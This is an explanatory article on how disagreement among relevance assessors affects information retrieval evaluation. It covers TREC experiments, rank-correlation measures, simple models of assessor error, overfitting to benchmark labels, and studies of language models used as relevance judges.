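To score a run on all the topics, she needed one set of labels per topic, so she picked one of the three assessors at random for each topic and used that person's labels. This gave her a complete label set that TREC might have ended up with if it had assigned different people. With three choices for each of 48 topics, there are 3⁴⁸ such sets, or about 8 × 10²², so she worked with a sample. For each sampled set, she computed the mean average precision of every run and ranked the runs. She also used sets that combined the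 assessors' opinions, as Lesk and Salton had done.

NIST's *Consistency* reports a mean Kendall's tau of 0.938 between rankings from different label sets. The 33 runs form 528 pairs, so about 16 pairs typically changed order from one label set to another.

Tau describes a whole ranking, but someone choosing between two systems needs to know how likely their order is to change with different assessors. Voorhees therefore also counted swaps. The swap probability for two runs is the fraction of sampled label sets that reverse their more common order. If run P beats run Q with 970 of 1,000 label sets and loses with the other 30, the swap probability is 3%. The maximum is 50%, when each run is ahead with half of the label sets. Swaps occurred in Voorhees's data, but Saracevic describes their probability as relatively small.

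In the TREC-6 study, the second set of labels came from the University of Waterloo team, and again the ranking changed little. The tau of 0.890 that Parry and colleagues list for Voorhees's paper most likely belongs to this study. They do not name the collection, but they describe its topics as having a title, a description and a narrative, whereas the TREC-4 topics had only a description. With 74 runs, a tau of 0.890 means that about 150 of the 2,701 pairs of runs appear in opposite order in the two rankings.

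The TREC-4 figure is probably a little too high. The two additional assessors read only a sample of the pool, so documents outside the sample were treated the same way in every label set. This made the sets more alike than three independent readings of the whole pool would have been. The lower tau for TREC-6 fits this explanation, but the two studies also differ in their topics, runs and assessors.

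Still, NIST reports similar correlations for other sets of queries, evaluation measures and types of assessor, and for judgments made by groups as well as individuals. NIST later used the same sampling of label sets for question answering at TREC. In 2025, Parry and colleagues repeated the procedure on a modern collection with graded labels and got a tau of about 0.90.

The systems' scores were much less stable than their order. In her slides *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, Voorhees notes that absolute scores change with the assessor and treats them as meaningless outside a comparison. For example, a different assessor's judgments could change a system's average precision from 0.30 without changing its rank.

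### How scores can change while the order stays

A small model explains how this is possible. Take assessor A's labels as the reference, and call the documents that A accepts good and the rest bad. Assessor B accepts a share *s* of the good documents and rejects a share *c* of the bad ones. If a share *p* of a system's results is good, its precision is *p* under A's labels. Under B's labels it is:

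observed precision = p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − c)

The first part is the good documents that B accepts, and the second is the bad ones that B accepts. Suppose system P has a precision of 0.80 and system Q has 0.70, with *s* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.8. Out of 100 documents from P, B accepts 72 of the 80 good ones and 4 of the 20 bad ones, which makes 76. Out of 100 from Q, B accepts 63 of the 70 good ones and 6 of the 30 bad ones, which makes 69. P's precision falls to 0.76 and Q's to 0.69, so P still ranks above Q.

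Rearranging the formula shows why:

observed precision = (1 − c) + p × (s + c − 1)

The first term is the same for every system. The second multiplies each system's precision by the same number, here 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7, so every gap between two systems shrinks to 70% of its size, and the gap between P and Q goes from 0.10 to 0.07. The order stays the same as long as *s* + *c* is greater than 1, which requires only that B accept good documents more often than bad ones. If the sum is exactly 1, B's labels are unrelated to A's and all the systems get the same score, and if it is below 1, the order reverses.

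A doesn't have to be right for this to hold. The arithmetic is the same whether B is making mistakes or has a different need in mind. The model is exact only for precision, because average precision and nDCG weight some ranks more than others, but similar reasoning applies to them.

The model also shows how a low overlap and a high tau can occur together. If A accepts 100 documents in a pool of 1,000, then with the same *s* and *c*, B accepts 90 of these and another 180 that A rejected. Their overlap is 90 / 280 = 0.32, about what Lesk and Salton measured, although B's labels preserve 70% of every gap between systems. Overlap is low mainly because A rejected 900 documents, so accepting even 20% of them gives B many extra documents. These extras raise the scores of all systems that return documents A rejected, at the same rate per rejected document.

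Real values of *s* and *c* vary a great deal, as in Sormunen's re-judging of TREC documents and the legal review at Verizon. *Mix and Match* (2018), a paper on combining expert and crowd labels, compares NIST assessors' judgements with those of paid online workers, after merging the workers' labels by a method that accounts for their reliability. In the collection where the workers did worse, they agreed with NIST on 76% of the documents NIST had called relevant and 70% of all documents, which implies agreement on about 63% of the rest. At Verizon, Team A accepted a smaller share of the good documents than these workers did, but rejected a larger share of the bad ones.

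| Reference labels | Second labels | *s* | *c* | A gap of 0.10 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, assessor A | Assessor B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.070 |
| TREC assessors | Sormunen's students | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.074 |
| NIST assessors | Online workers, merged | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.039 |
| Original Verizon lawyers | Team A | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.027 |

Even in the last row, the better system would be ahead on average, but its lead would be so small that other sources of error could easily hide it.

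### What the model takes for granted

The model makes the strong assumption that *s* and *c* are the same for every system. Suppose B still accepts 90% of Q's good documents but only 80% of P's, perhaps because P tends to find good documents that B has trouble recognising. P's score then falls to 0.80 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.68, and Q leads with 0.69. A difference of ten percentage points in how well B recognises good documents is enough to reverse a ten-point lead. Adding more topics doesn't reduce this error, because it shifts the result in the same direction each time.

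There must also be enough topics for chance errors to average out. The share of good documents that B accepts varies around 90% from topic to topic, and on a single topic a few unlucky decisions can put the worse system ahead. To estimate the size of this effect, suppose that P and Q each return ten documents per topic, with none in common, that 80% of P's documents and 70% of Q's are good, and that B decides on each document independently.

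| Topics | Chance that B's labels put Q ahead of P |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32% |
| 7 | 10% |
| 25 | 0.8% |
| 50 | 0.04% |

The table counts a tie as half a reversal. The results agree with Burgin's finding that results changed for many individual queries but not for the average of 100 queries. NIST's *Why Is Relative Effectiveness Stable?* also reports that the rankings were still highly correlated even when there were only 25 topics.

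One of the seven studies Saracevic found did not produce a stable ranking. In 1996 Wallis and Thom compared two retrieval techniques on just seven queries from a collection of computer science papers. Two new judges read 80 top-ranked documents per query. Their overlap with the original assessors was 0.48, clearly higher than in Lesk and Salton's study. The top technique still was not the same across the original labels and the two merged sets. Higher agreement could not make up for having so few queries, and the scores were close enough that a few changed labels would have altered the order.

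The size of the gap matters as much as the number of topics. If P's true lead over Q were 0.02 instead of 0.10, B's labels would put Q ahead about a quarter of the time, even with 50 topics. A large set of runs therefore has a high tau partly because many pairs are far apart, and almost any assessor would put those pairs in the same order.

The table is too optimistic in one respect, because assessors do not judge each document independently. An assessor who reads a topic narrowly will reject a whole group of documents for the same reason, so errors tend to cluster within a topic. Judging more documents per topic does little to cancel out these errors. Adding topics works better, at least if a misreading is equally likely to favour either system.

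### A core that everyone accepts

Some good documents are easier to recognise than others, but the model does not account for this. Lesk and Salton attributed the stability of rankings to assessors agreeing most about the documents that systems rank highest. Those documents also affect the scores most. Suppose a topic has three relevant documents and a system puts them at ranks 1, 2 and 9, for an average precision of 0.78. A second assessor who rejects the one at rank 9 raises the score by 0.22, to 1.00. Rejecting the one at rank 1 instead lowers it by 0.42, to 0.36.

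NIST similarly explains that most topics have a core of relevant documents that assessors agree on, and that retrieval systems rank these documents ahead of more marginal ones.

The TREC-4 overlaps give some support to the first part. The overlap was about 0.45 for two assessors and 0.30 for all three. If the assessors' lists were of similar length, a document that one assessor accepted had about a 62% chance of being accepted by another, and a document that two had accepted had a nearly 80% chance of being accepted by the third. Some documents are thus easier to agree on than others, as expected if there is a core, though this rough calculation cannot show how sharply the core is separated from the rest.

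Later studies also find that most disagreement concerns borderline documents. Parry and colleagues had assessors judge 800 passages that the original assessors had graded as not relevant. Only 13% got a different grade, and 77% of those moved up one step. When passages with higher original grades changed, they often moved down one step. Just nine passages went from the lowest grade to the highest. In some cases, this was because the passage referred to its subject only as "it" or "they" and the assessors differed on whether it had to make sense on its own.

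Lesk and Salton's explanation, that people tend to agree on highly ranked documents, seems sound for relevant documents but doubtful for irrelevant ones. A relevant document near the top of many rankings is probably an obvious one. But an irrelevant document near the top has usually got there by resembling a relevant one, so people should disagree about it more. In *Mix and Match*, the online workers agreed with NIST less often on the documents that NIST had rejected than on those it had accepted. Sormunen's students, however, hardly ever accepted a document that TREC had rejected, perhaps because TREC's lenient standard leaves few near misses among the rejected documents.

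This explanation also has a limit that mattered less in 1968. A shared core of relevant documents keeps the ranking of two systems stable when one finds the core and the other does not. If both systems put the whole core at the top, their scores differ only because of the marginal documents, on which assessors disagree.

### Harter's objection

Between the early experiments and those at TREC, Harter (1996) argued in *Variations in relevance assessments and the measurement of retrieval effectiveness* that the field relied on an assumption it had barely tested. He wrote that researchers knew relevance judgements varied widely, but that the effect on measured performance was "almost completely unstudied". He wanted a series of rigorous tests to establish when the variation matters. He also argued that evaluation should reflect real users, whose judgements depend on their situation and state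 of mind as well as on a document's topic.

Harter knew about the studies by Lesk and Salton, Cleverdon, Kazhdan and Burgin, but according to Saracevic, he mostly dismissed them because they had not dealt with the variables associated with real users. Saracevic thinks that four experiments with similar results deserved more credit. They did as evidence about rankings, but none compared more than 19 methods, so they could hardly settle how widely the result holds.

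Voorhees answered the part of the objection about missing tests. She used dozens of runs from competing groups, two collections and a very large number of possible label sets, and measured how often particular pairs of runs changed places. She also narrowed the question, arguing that because a test collection is meant to compare systems, differences in judgements matter only if they change the relative scores. This is a fair reply to concerns about rankings, but she gave up on the absolute values of precision and recall, which Lesk and Salton had still hoped to defend.

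Her experiments did not test whether the rankings would hold for real users. They replaced one assessor with another, but every assessor read a written topic and judged whether documents were about it. Someone who needs the information may reject a document that is on topic because it is too technical or contains nothing new to them. If no assessor takes this into account, every label set contains the same error, and the rankings can agree almost perfectly with one another, giving a high tau, while differing from the one that users would produce.

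Voorhees acknowledges the problem, listing among the criticisms of test collections that topical similarity is not the same as usefulness and that fixed judgements cannot follow a user whose needs change. She replies that the method works in practice, since many techniques developed in the laboratory have gone on to improve systems in use. That evidence is relevant, and probably the best reply available, but it concerns the techniques that succeeded and does not show how often a laboratory ranking would have misled the people who built those systems.

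## When does disagreement change which system comes out ahead?

A second assessor can put the worse of two systems ahead by being easier on its mistakes. Take P and Q again, with true precisions of 0.80 and 0.70, and assessors who accept 90% of good documents and reject 80% of bad ones. If they treat both systems alike, P scores 0.76 and Q 0.69. Now suppose that Q's bad documents look convincing, perhaps because they use all the right vocabulary, and the assessors reject only half of them. Out of 100 documents from Q, they accept 63 of the 70 good ones and 15 of the 30 bad ones:

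Q's observed precision = 0.70 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.78

P still scores 0.76, so Q comes out ahead. The two would tie if the assessors accepted only 43% of Q's bad documents, compared with 20% of P's. A smaller bias is enough when the systems are closer in true precision. If Q's true precision were 0.78, the two would tie if the assessors accepted 26% of Q's bad documents.

Adding topics makes the wrong result more likely. With ten documents per topic from each system, judged independently as before, Q comes out ahead about 55% of the time with one topic, 82% with 50 and 97% with 200.

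Real assessors seem more likely to accept some systems' bad documents than others'. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* relates disagreement in TREC-4 to how highly the runs ranked each document on average. If the first assessor had rejected a document, the second nearly always agreed when hardly any run had ranked it high, but was likely to accept it when many runs had. A system that makes the same mistakes as other systems therefore tends to get more credit for them than a system that makes unusual ones.

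The same paper also gives a reason not to exaggerate this effect. It used the pattern to generate artificial, rank-based labels and compared the results with those from a real second assessor. The rank-based labels reproduced the systems' scores with a typical error of 0.015 to 0.035 in mean average precision, whereas labels generated with fixed error rates were off by 0.10 or more. But the fixed-rate labels reproduced the real assessor's ranking of the systems more closely, with a tau of 0.91 to 0.92, compared with 0.85 to 0.87 for the rank-based labels. The paper explains that the rank-based labels favoured "conformist" systems, so real assessors presumably favour such systems less than the simulation did.

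### Lenient assessors and outsiders

In 2010 Carterette and Soboroff added systematic errors to the labels from TREC's Million Query track to imitate strict and lenient assessors. Lenient assessors disrupted the system rankings, while strict ones left them stable. A likely reason is that long result lists contain many more irrelevant documents than relevant ones. If a system returns 20 relevant documents in 100, a strict assessor can wrongly reject at most 20, but a lenient one can wrongly accept up to 80. The documents that lenient assessors wrongly accept are probably the convincing ones, and some systems return more of these than others.

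Assessors who lack the background of the people searching can also change the ranking of systems. In *Relevance assessment*, Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008) compared three classes of judge. "Gold" judges were experts in the search task who had written the topics, "silver" judges were experts who had not, and "bronze" judges were not experts and had not written the topics. The topics came from TREC's 2007 Enterprise track, which involved searching the web pages of CSIRO, Australia's national research agency. Agreement on individual documents was low between all three classes.

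*Assessors Agreement* (Palotti, Zuccon and colleagues, 2016) gives the resulting correlations for the 33 topics in the comparison. Replacing gold judges with silver ones hardly changed the ranking, with a tau of 0.96 or 0.94 depending on the measure. With bronze judges, tau fell to 0.73 and 0.66, so 14% to 17% of the pairs of systems changed order. Bailey and colleagues call the differences between the three sets of labels small but consistent, which seems to understate the differences for bronze judges. They still recommend gold judges and doubt that bronze ones can replace them.

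Missing information may have been part of the problem. In 2008 CSIRO had nobody available to judge, so the research groups taking part in the track judged instead. The *Overview of the TREC 2008 Enterprise Track* (2008) reports, based on the previous year's data, that such judges needed extra material to match CSIRO's insiders. The topics were based on emails to CSIRO's enquiries service, and the organisers now also gave the judges the final response to each email.

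Palotti and colleagues found a similar problem in medicine, using about a million health web pages and 66 queries. The query writers had seen pictures or videos of a medical condition and typed what a worried patient might, such as "dry red and scaly feet in children" for ringworm. Five medical students, paid 20 euros an hour, supplied the official labels. Unpaid medical students then judged documents for 44 of the queries as a class exercise, and volunteers without medical training judged the same documents. The researchers ranked 42 runs with each set of labels. The table gives the tau between each alternative ranking and the ranking from the paid students' labels.

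| Labels | Precision at 10 | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid medical students | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Volunteers without medical training | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Random labels | 0.42 | 0.60 |

When systems were ranked by mean average precision, the unpaid medical students' labels reproduced the official ranking barely better than random labels did. Random labels probably get as high as 0.60 because documents outside the pool count as not relevant, so a run that returns many judged documents scores well even when the labels are random.

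Medical knowledge does not explain these results, since the volunteers did better than the unpaid students on one measure and worse on the other. The unpaid students had no training for the task and little time. They tended to judge whether a page matched the query, while the paid students had to judge whether it supported the correct diagnosis. A page about athlete's foot or eczema matches a query about dry, scaly feet but could mislead a parent whose child has ringworm. On the topics that both the unpaid students and one of the paid students graded, the unpaid students' grades averaged 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 2, and the paid student's averaged 0.02.

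Palotti and colleagues contrast these results with those for pairs of paid students, where tau was 0.90 to 0.96. But only 13 of the 66 queries had labels from two paid students. For the other 53, both rankings were based on the same labels, so tau was almost bound to be high. The difference between within-group and between-group disagreement is therefore probably smaller than it appears from these figures.

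Sakai, Tao and colleagues served as the gold assessors in *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments* (2023). They wrote 50 web search topics from their own interests and judged the documents. A group of five students at Waseda University, paid by the hour, and a group of five professional labellers from a Chinese company then judged the same documents. The correlations below are for 18 runs on 25 of the topics.

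| | Students | Professional labellers |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per document | 21 seconds | 41 seconds |
| Share of documents accepted | 46% | 36% |
| Agreement with the topic writers (weighted kappa) | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Tau with the topic writers' ranking, by nDCG | 0.49 | 0.74 |

The topic writers accepted 31% of the documents. The students were the most lenient, and their ranking of the systems was the furthest from the writers', which fits Carterette and Soboroff's simulations. About a quarter of the pairs of systems changed order under the students' labels, although the students agreed with the writers on single documents only slightly less than the professionals did. Sakai and colleagues conclude that assessors' motivation and training may matter more than whether they wrote the topics.

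The two taus are imprecise because there were so few runs. Their 95% intervals are 0.19 to 0.71 and 0.54 to 0.86. The ranking was unstable for other reasons too. Even with the writers' own labels for every topic, the rankings from two halves of the topic set had a tau of only 0.62.

The writers' labels were not reliable enough to serve as the truth either. The writers rechecked 218 documents that they had rejected but both outsiders had accepted, with at least one outsider giving the top grade. Almost half turned out to be relevant. So when outsiders' labels change a ranking, the new order may sometimes be better.

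How assessors work also affects their labels. Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022) report in *The Crowd is Made of People* that crowd workers' judgements varied with the time of day, the day of the week and fatigue. The workers also showed anchoring and a bias related to the left side of the screen. Such effects need not harm a ranking if they affect all systems equally, but fatigue would harm it if workers always saw one system's results last.

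The order in which assessors see documents can favour some systems in a similar way. NTCIR, a Japanese counterpart of TREC, has long had assessors start with the documents that many runs ranked high. In earlier work with 36 runs, Sakai and others compared this order with a random one, and the two resulting system rankings by nDCG had a tau of 0.78 to 0.91. The NTCIR order tends to make assessors favour the popular documents. Sakai and colleagues think this bias may be an advantage, because new systems are also likely to return popular documents and so get a fairer score. But it may disadvantage a system that finds good documents the others miss.

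### A modern collection judged again

Most of the classic evidence for stable rankings comes from collections with carefully written topics and yes-or-no labels, and from systems that mainly matched words. Parry and colleagues tested whether rankings are also stable on the passage collection of TREC's 2019 Deep Learning track, a standard test for modern rankers. It contains about 8.8 million short passages and 43 judged topics, which are real Bing queries without narratives. The original assessors graded passages as non-relevant, related, highly relevant or perfectly relevant.

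Eight academics who work on retrieval supplied the new labels. Two of them judged each topic, and each person judged 1,125 passages on average. They read every passage the original assessor had graded as at least related, plus a sample of the rejected ones. They knew labels already existed but could not see them. To read up on an unfamiliar subject, they had to use a special search engine, because an ordinary one might have led them to the official labels.

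The new assessors agreed somewhat better with each other than with the original ones.

| Cohen's kappa | Four grades | Two grades |
|---|---|---|
| Original and new assessors | 0.11–0.19 | 0.28–0.31 |
| The two new assessors | 0.19–0.27 | 0.34–0.47 |

The new assessors had similar jobs and worked under the same conditions, so this is not surprising. But even their agreement was low.

Parry and colleagues also summarise agreement as an overlap of 0.15 and list it next to 0.36 for Voorhees's study and 0.30 for Lesk and Salton's. These figures are not directly comparable, because Parry and colleagues divide matching labels by all labels, so a passage that everyone rejects counts as a match. Under their definition, the two assessors in the first worked example would have an overlap of 0.81 instead of 0.49. The 0.15 is also based on four grades, whereas the older figures use two. The 0.15 may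 itself be wrong, because the published four-grade overlaps between original and new labels equal the published kappas to two decimals in all four groups of assessors.

To find out how much the missing narratives mattered, the researchers chose three queries, one each with low, medium and high agreement. For each query, they gave half of the assessors one assessor-written narrative and the other half another, and had everyone judge the same passages. Even with a fixed narrative, agreement was clearly lowest on the low-agreement query. Kappa was 24% higher on the medium-agreement query than on the low-agreement one in one group, and 46% higher in the other. From the medium-agreement query to the high-agreement one, kappa fell by 8% in one group and rose by 19% in the other.

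Parry and colleagues conclude that disagreement comes mainly from ambiguity in the query, whatever the narrative. The trial had only three queries, which is too few to settle this. The percentages also compare different queries under fixed narratives, so they don't show how much a narrative improves agreement on the same query.

The ranking of systems changed little despite this disagreement. Replacing all the original labels with the new assessors' labels gave a mean tau of 0.879 with the official ranking. Picking one of the three assessors at random for each topic, as Voorhees had done, gave 0.897. The second figure is higher partly because, on average, a third of the topics keep their official labels. The study therefore reproduces the classic result with short passages, bare queries and four relevance grades.

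Systems that match words mostly kept their ranks when the labels changed. Older neural rankers moved more, but in no consistent direction. The biggest changes were among rankers that use a large language model to order passages, or that were trained by distillation, which means learning to imitate a stronger model's output. Some of these systems led their rivals by a large margin on average but still frequently changed places with them.

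Using a language model does not by itself make a system's rank fragile. Rankers based on GPT-4o fell significantly under the new labels when they reordered results from BM25, a standard word-matching formula, but were more stable when they reordered the output of a neural system. RankZephyr, a smaller model distilled from larger ones, often rose.

### Overfitting to one assessor's labels

Parry and colleagues suspect that some systems have become too well adapted to the original labels. Researchers cited the collection 32 times at two conferences in 2024 alone, and most of them probably used it to test their systems. A research group that tries ten variants of a ranker and keeps the one with the best score has selected partly for the preferences of the assessors who labelled the collection. Other groups then use successful rankers as teachers for new models, or take training examples from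 their results. The assessors' preferences can thus spread to models developed without the labels.

Tuning a ranker to one assessor's judgments is more harmful than ordinary disagreement, because it makes errors favour particular systems. Suppose that for "is cdg airport in main paris" the original assessor rated highly any passage that places the airport near Paris. A ranker tuned on the collection might learn to prefer such passages. It would score higher on this topic without being more useful to someone who wants the travel time, and it would fall behind if the assessor insisted on travel times.

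To estimate how high a system can score without such adaptation, the researchers treated the new assessors as search systems. They sorted the passages for each topic by the average of the two new grades and scored the resulting ranking against the original labels. This ranking had an nDCG of 0.81 over the first ten ranks, with a margin of about 0.05 either way. Sorting by the lower of the two grades gave 0.76, and by the higher, 0.79. The best search systems they considered scored between 0.78 and 0.80, so the collection could no longer show whether these systems were worse than people at ordering passages. People still found more of the relevant passages, with up to 86% in their first 100, compared with at most 69% for the systems.

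A system scores 1 if it orders its top results exactly as the original assessor's grades require. Two careful readers with the same queries reached only about 0.81, so a system well above that would have to predict the original assessor's grades better than they did. Parry and colleagues suggest treating such a score as a sign of possible overfitting, and argue that a test collection can expire. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may well be closer to 0.81.

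However, a system could exceed 0.81 for legitimate reasons. The figure depends on these eight academics, and those from outside the United States had difficulty with queries about American topics. An assessor who knew the background might predict the original labels better, as might a language model with that background information.

The evidence that systems have already overfitted is also indirect. Overfitting would explain why some heavily tuned rankers lose ground with new labels, but it doesn't easily explain why RankZephyr gained. It also doesn't explain why GPT-4o's stability depended on the list it started from. Parry and colleagues think this is probably due to positional bias, meaning that the order in which such rankers receive the passages influences their output. Relabelling the same collection cannot fully separate these explanations. Comparing older and newer systems on a fresh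 set of topics would be a better test, because nobody could have tuned a system to those labels.

### Reversals among the best systems

Tau can be high even when the order at the top of a ranking is completely reversed. Fifty runs form 1,225 pairs, and the best five form only ten of them. If a new assessor reversed the order of the best five and changed nothing else, tau would still be 0.98. Reversing the whole top ten affects 45 pairs and leaves tau at 0.93, close to the value in Voorhees's TREC-4 study. Such reversals are most likely when the best runs all find the documents that everyone accepts as relevant, because the runs then differ only on borderline documents.

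Results from Scholer and colleagues show that tau can be similar in two tracks even when the top of the ranking changes by different amounts. They divided the relevant documents for each topic into those the assessor had judged earlier and those judged later, and ranked the automatic runs with each half. Tau was 0.63 for the 2001 web track and 0.61 for the 2006 Terabyte track, but only five of the top ten systems were the same in both rankings in 2001, compared with eight in 2006. In TREC-8, tau was 0.40 and only three were the same. Disagreement is not the only cause of these changes, because the two halves contain different documents, often from different newspapers. Still, the results show that a reader who wants to know about the best systems needs a separate figure for them.

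Besides tau, Parry and colleagues calculated rank-biased overlap, a similarity measure that gives more weight to the top of a ranking, and got 0.89 to 0.90. So the new labels did not cause widespread reordering at the top of their ranking.

### What significance tests leave out

To test whether one system's lead over another is real, researchers usually calculate the difference between the two systems' scores on each topic, then compare the average difference with how much the differences vary between topics. If the lead is large and fairly steady, they call it statistically significant. The test allows for the possibility that other topics would have given a different result, but it treats the relevance labels as fixed.

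When different people judge different topics, the test accounts for part of the uncertainty from assessors, because one person's odd reading of a topic shows up as variation between topics. It does not account for tendencies that all the assessors share, or show how the result would change with a different group of assessors, such as experts in place of crowd workers.

*Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* tries to include assessors in the significance test by repeatedly drawing new samples of topics for the TREC-4 runs and combining them with labels from simulated second assessors. About a tenth of the pairs of systems switched between significant and not significant, but roughly as many gained significance as lost it, so the total hardly changed. Varying only the assessors produced less variation than varying the topics did. The paper concludes that significance is "fairly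 robust" to disagreement.

That is more reassuring about chance disagreement than about bias, because the simulated assessors, unlike real ones, made an independent random decision on each document. The authors also suspect that the differences between some pairs of systems became significant only because the simulation favoured certain systems.

In the example of P and Q, the assessors all tend to judge Q's bad documents too favorably. Q's observed lead is only 0.02, which would often not be significant with 50 topics but, under the same assumptions as before, nearly always would be with 1,000. The larger experiment would reliably show that such assessors prefer Q's results, although P returns more good documents.

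## Can a language model replace the human relevance assessor?

At TREC 2024, NIST's assessors judged passages for 27 of the 301 topics by the usual manual process, and for about 60 more with help from a language model. The model also judged passages for all 301 on its own. Being able to cover so many topics is the main reason for using models as relevance assessors, but it also changes the errors that can affect a ranking. A model's odd tendencies affect every topic, rather than only the share that one person would judge.

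### How a model assigns relevance labels

Bing has used language models alongside expert human labellers since late 2022, with a method that Thomas and others at Microsoft described in 2024. They chose their prompt by comparing the model's labels with feedback from real searchers. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) report in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* that Thomas's team found the model could do much better than outside human judges. The model was a private version of GPT-4, so Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the method in *UMBRELA* as a free tool that works with a publicly available model.

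UMBRELA judges one passage at a time. The prompt contains the query, the passage and four grades:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The passage has nothing to do with the query |
| 1 | It seems related but contains no part of an answer |
| 2 | It contains at least part of an answer, perhaps unclear or buried in other material |
| 3 | It is dedicated to the query and contains at least part of an answer |

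The prompt tells the model to consider the intent behind the search, measure how well the passage matches a likely intent and how trustworthy the passage is, and weigh these to decide on a final grade. The model returns only the grade.

For TREC 2025, Upadhyay and colleagues adapted the prompt to the track's five grades and gave each model the list of subtopics that the human assessors used. They also told it to lower the grade by one or two steps if a passage contained unrelated material, a rule that does not appear in their description of the assessors' scale. They used several models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3 32B and two sizes of GPT-OSS), hoping a varied panel would give more robust labels than any one model.

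Relevance labels can vary a lot with the choice of model and prompt. *Judging the Judges* (2025) collects 42 sets of labels that eight research teams generated with language models for a single challenge.

### Agreement on single passages

The 2025 track also invited groups to submit relevance labels instead of search results. Five groups submitted 36 sets of labels. The best reached an "agreement fraction" of 0.30 to 0.34 with the NIST assessors, and Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that the task remains difficult for models.

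This fraction is probably the share of passage pairs that the model and the assessor put in the same order, rather than the share of identical labels on the five-grade scale. The track's overview describes a comparison of pairwise agreement, ties and disagreements, and gives a fraction even for submissions that did not use the five grades. If ties count separately, even a very good judge could score well below 1. Kappa is easier to interpret. The highest kappa was 0.21, for GPT-OSS 120B, and most were below 0.15.

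These kappas are low, but people also agree poorly when they have many grades to choose from. Both people and models have re-judged the 2019 Deep Learning collection, which allows a rough comparison. The human figures come from the relabelling by Parry and colleagues, and the model figures come from Balog and colleagues and from *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026), which uses re-rankers (models built to reorder search results) as judges.

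| Kappa with the original assessors | Two grades | Four grades |
|---|---|---|
| New human assessors | 0.28–0.31 | 0.11–0.19 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| UMBRELA with GPT-4o | 0.50 | |
| Rank1-7B, a re-ranker | 0.43 | |

The models agreed with the original assessors more closely than the eight retrieval academics did. On the 2020 collection, Rank1-7B and UMBRELA both reached a kappa of 0.45. However, the comparison favors the models because the academics judged only a sample of the passages that the original assessors had rejected, and so saw fewer of the easy cases. The models may also have been trained on the official labels, which have been public for years.

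Small models can be useless as assessors. In Balog and colleagues' test, Gemini 1.0 Nano had a kappa of about zero. In *LLMs as Assessors* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B accepted so many irrelevant documents that its results were worse than random. More capable models were more conservative.

Even capable models tend to grade more leniently than human assessors. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) compared UMBRELA, running on GPT-4o, with NIST's assessors at TREC 2024. Of an average of 332 pooled passages per topic, the assessors graded 157 as "related" or higher, while UMBRELA graded 225 as "related" or higher.

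Some of the extra passages came from inferences that the assessors did not accept. For a query about the changes Marius made in the Roman empire, UMBRELA gave the top grade to a page of riddle-like clues that describe Marius without naming him. For a query about disposing of electronic devices, it gave the top grade to a page about recycling batteries and light bulbs. Assessors rejected both pages. But the assessors also made strange decisions. For a query about cancer rates on "the east coast", one gave the top grade to a document about cancer among people of Eastern European Jewish heritage.

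### Agreement on rankings

Upadhyay and colleagues ranked the TREC 2024 runs first with UMBRELA's labels and then with the assessors' labels, using the 27 topics that people had judged without help.

| Measure | Tau over whole runs | Average tau for single topics |
|---|---|---|
| nDCG, first 20 ranks | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| nDCG, first 100 ranks | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Recall, first 100 ranks | 0.93 | 0.83 |

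A tau of 0.55 means that, on a typical topic, the model and the assessor rank more than a fifth of the pairs of runs in opposite order. Averaging over topics removes most of these reversals. The first row's run-level tau was 0.77 with random samples of nine topics and 0.81 with 18.

For TREC 2025, the published scores of 46 retrieval runs on 22 topics imply a run-level tau of about 0.92 between the panel's ranking and the assessors', using nDCG over the first 30 ranks. The two rankings ordered 41 of the 1,035 pairs of runs differently. But one of the organisers' own label submissions, which appears to come from this panel, had a kappa of only 0.18 with the assessors. Two human assessors can also produce nearly identical rankings from labels that match poorly.

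Fernandes and Pereira (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval*, found the same pattern with Jev, a new kind of model that makes structured decisions but does not write text. On two collections labelled by experts, Jev gave the same grade as the experts for 55% and 65% of the documents, and the tau between system rankings was 0.90 to 0.93. The rankings covered only 15 systems on one collection and 16 on the other, and several were variants of one method.

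Whether model labels are good enough also depends on the measure. *NormasTCU* (2026) reports that, in previous tests on one of those two collections, model labels were good enough to compare systems by nDCG or by the rank of the first relevant document, but not by precision or recall over the first ten results. Relevant documents are scarce in such specialised collections, so a lenient judge's false positives may outnumber the truly relevant documents in a list of ten. Precision counts a false positive at rank 10 as heavily as one at rank 1.

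Upadhyay and colleagues concluded from the 2024 results that UMBRELA's labels can replace manual ones for ranking runs. They also tested two ways of combining people and models. In one, the model removed passages it considered irrelevant before the assessor saw the pool, and in the other, the assessor corrected the model's grades. Both reduced the pool by about 40%, but neither brought the run ranking noticeably closer to the model's. They took this to mean that paying people to help the model has no obvious benefit. The three conditions used different topics, so the test is rather indirect.

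Correcting the model's grades raised the average tau for single topics from 0.55 to 0.72. The gain is doubtful because an assessor who sees the model's grade may simply accept it. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which people who saw a model's answer first tended to accept it even when it was clearly wrong.

Clarke and Dietz (*LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, 2024) use the same TREC 2024 data to dispute the conclusion that language models can replace human assessors. They argue that easily recognised weak runs raised tau. Without the bottom 15 of the 75 runs, tau fell from 0.89 to about 0.84, and among the top 20 it was 0.51.

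The 2025 scores look better in this respect. Tau was about 0.81 among the 20 runs ranked highest by the assessors' labels, though it was again only 0.51 among the top ten.

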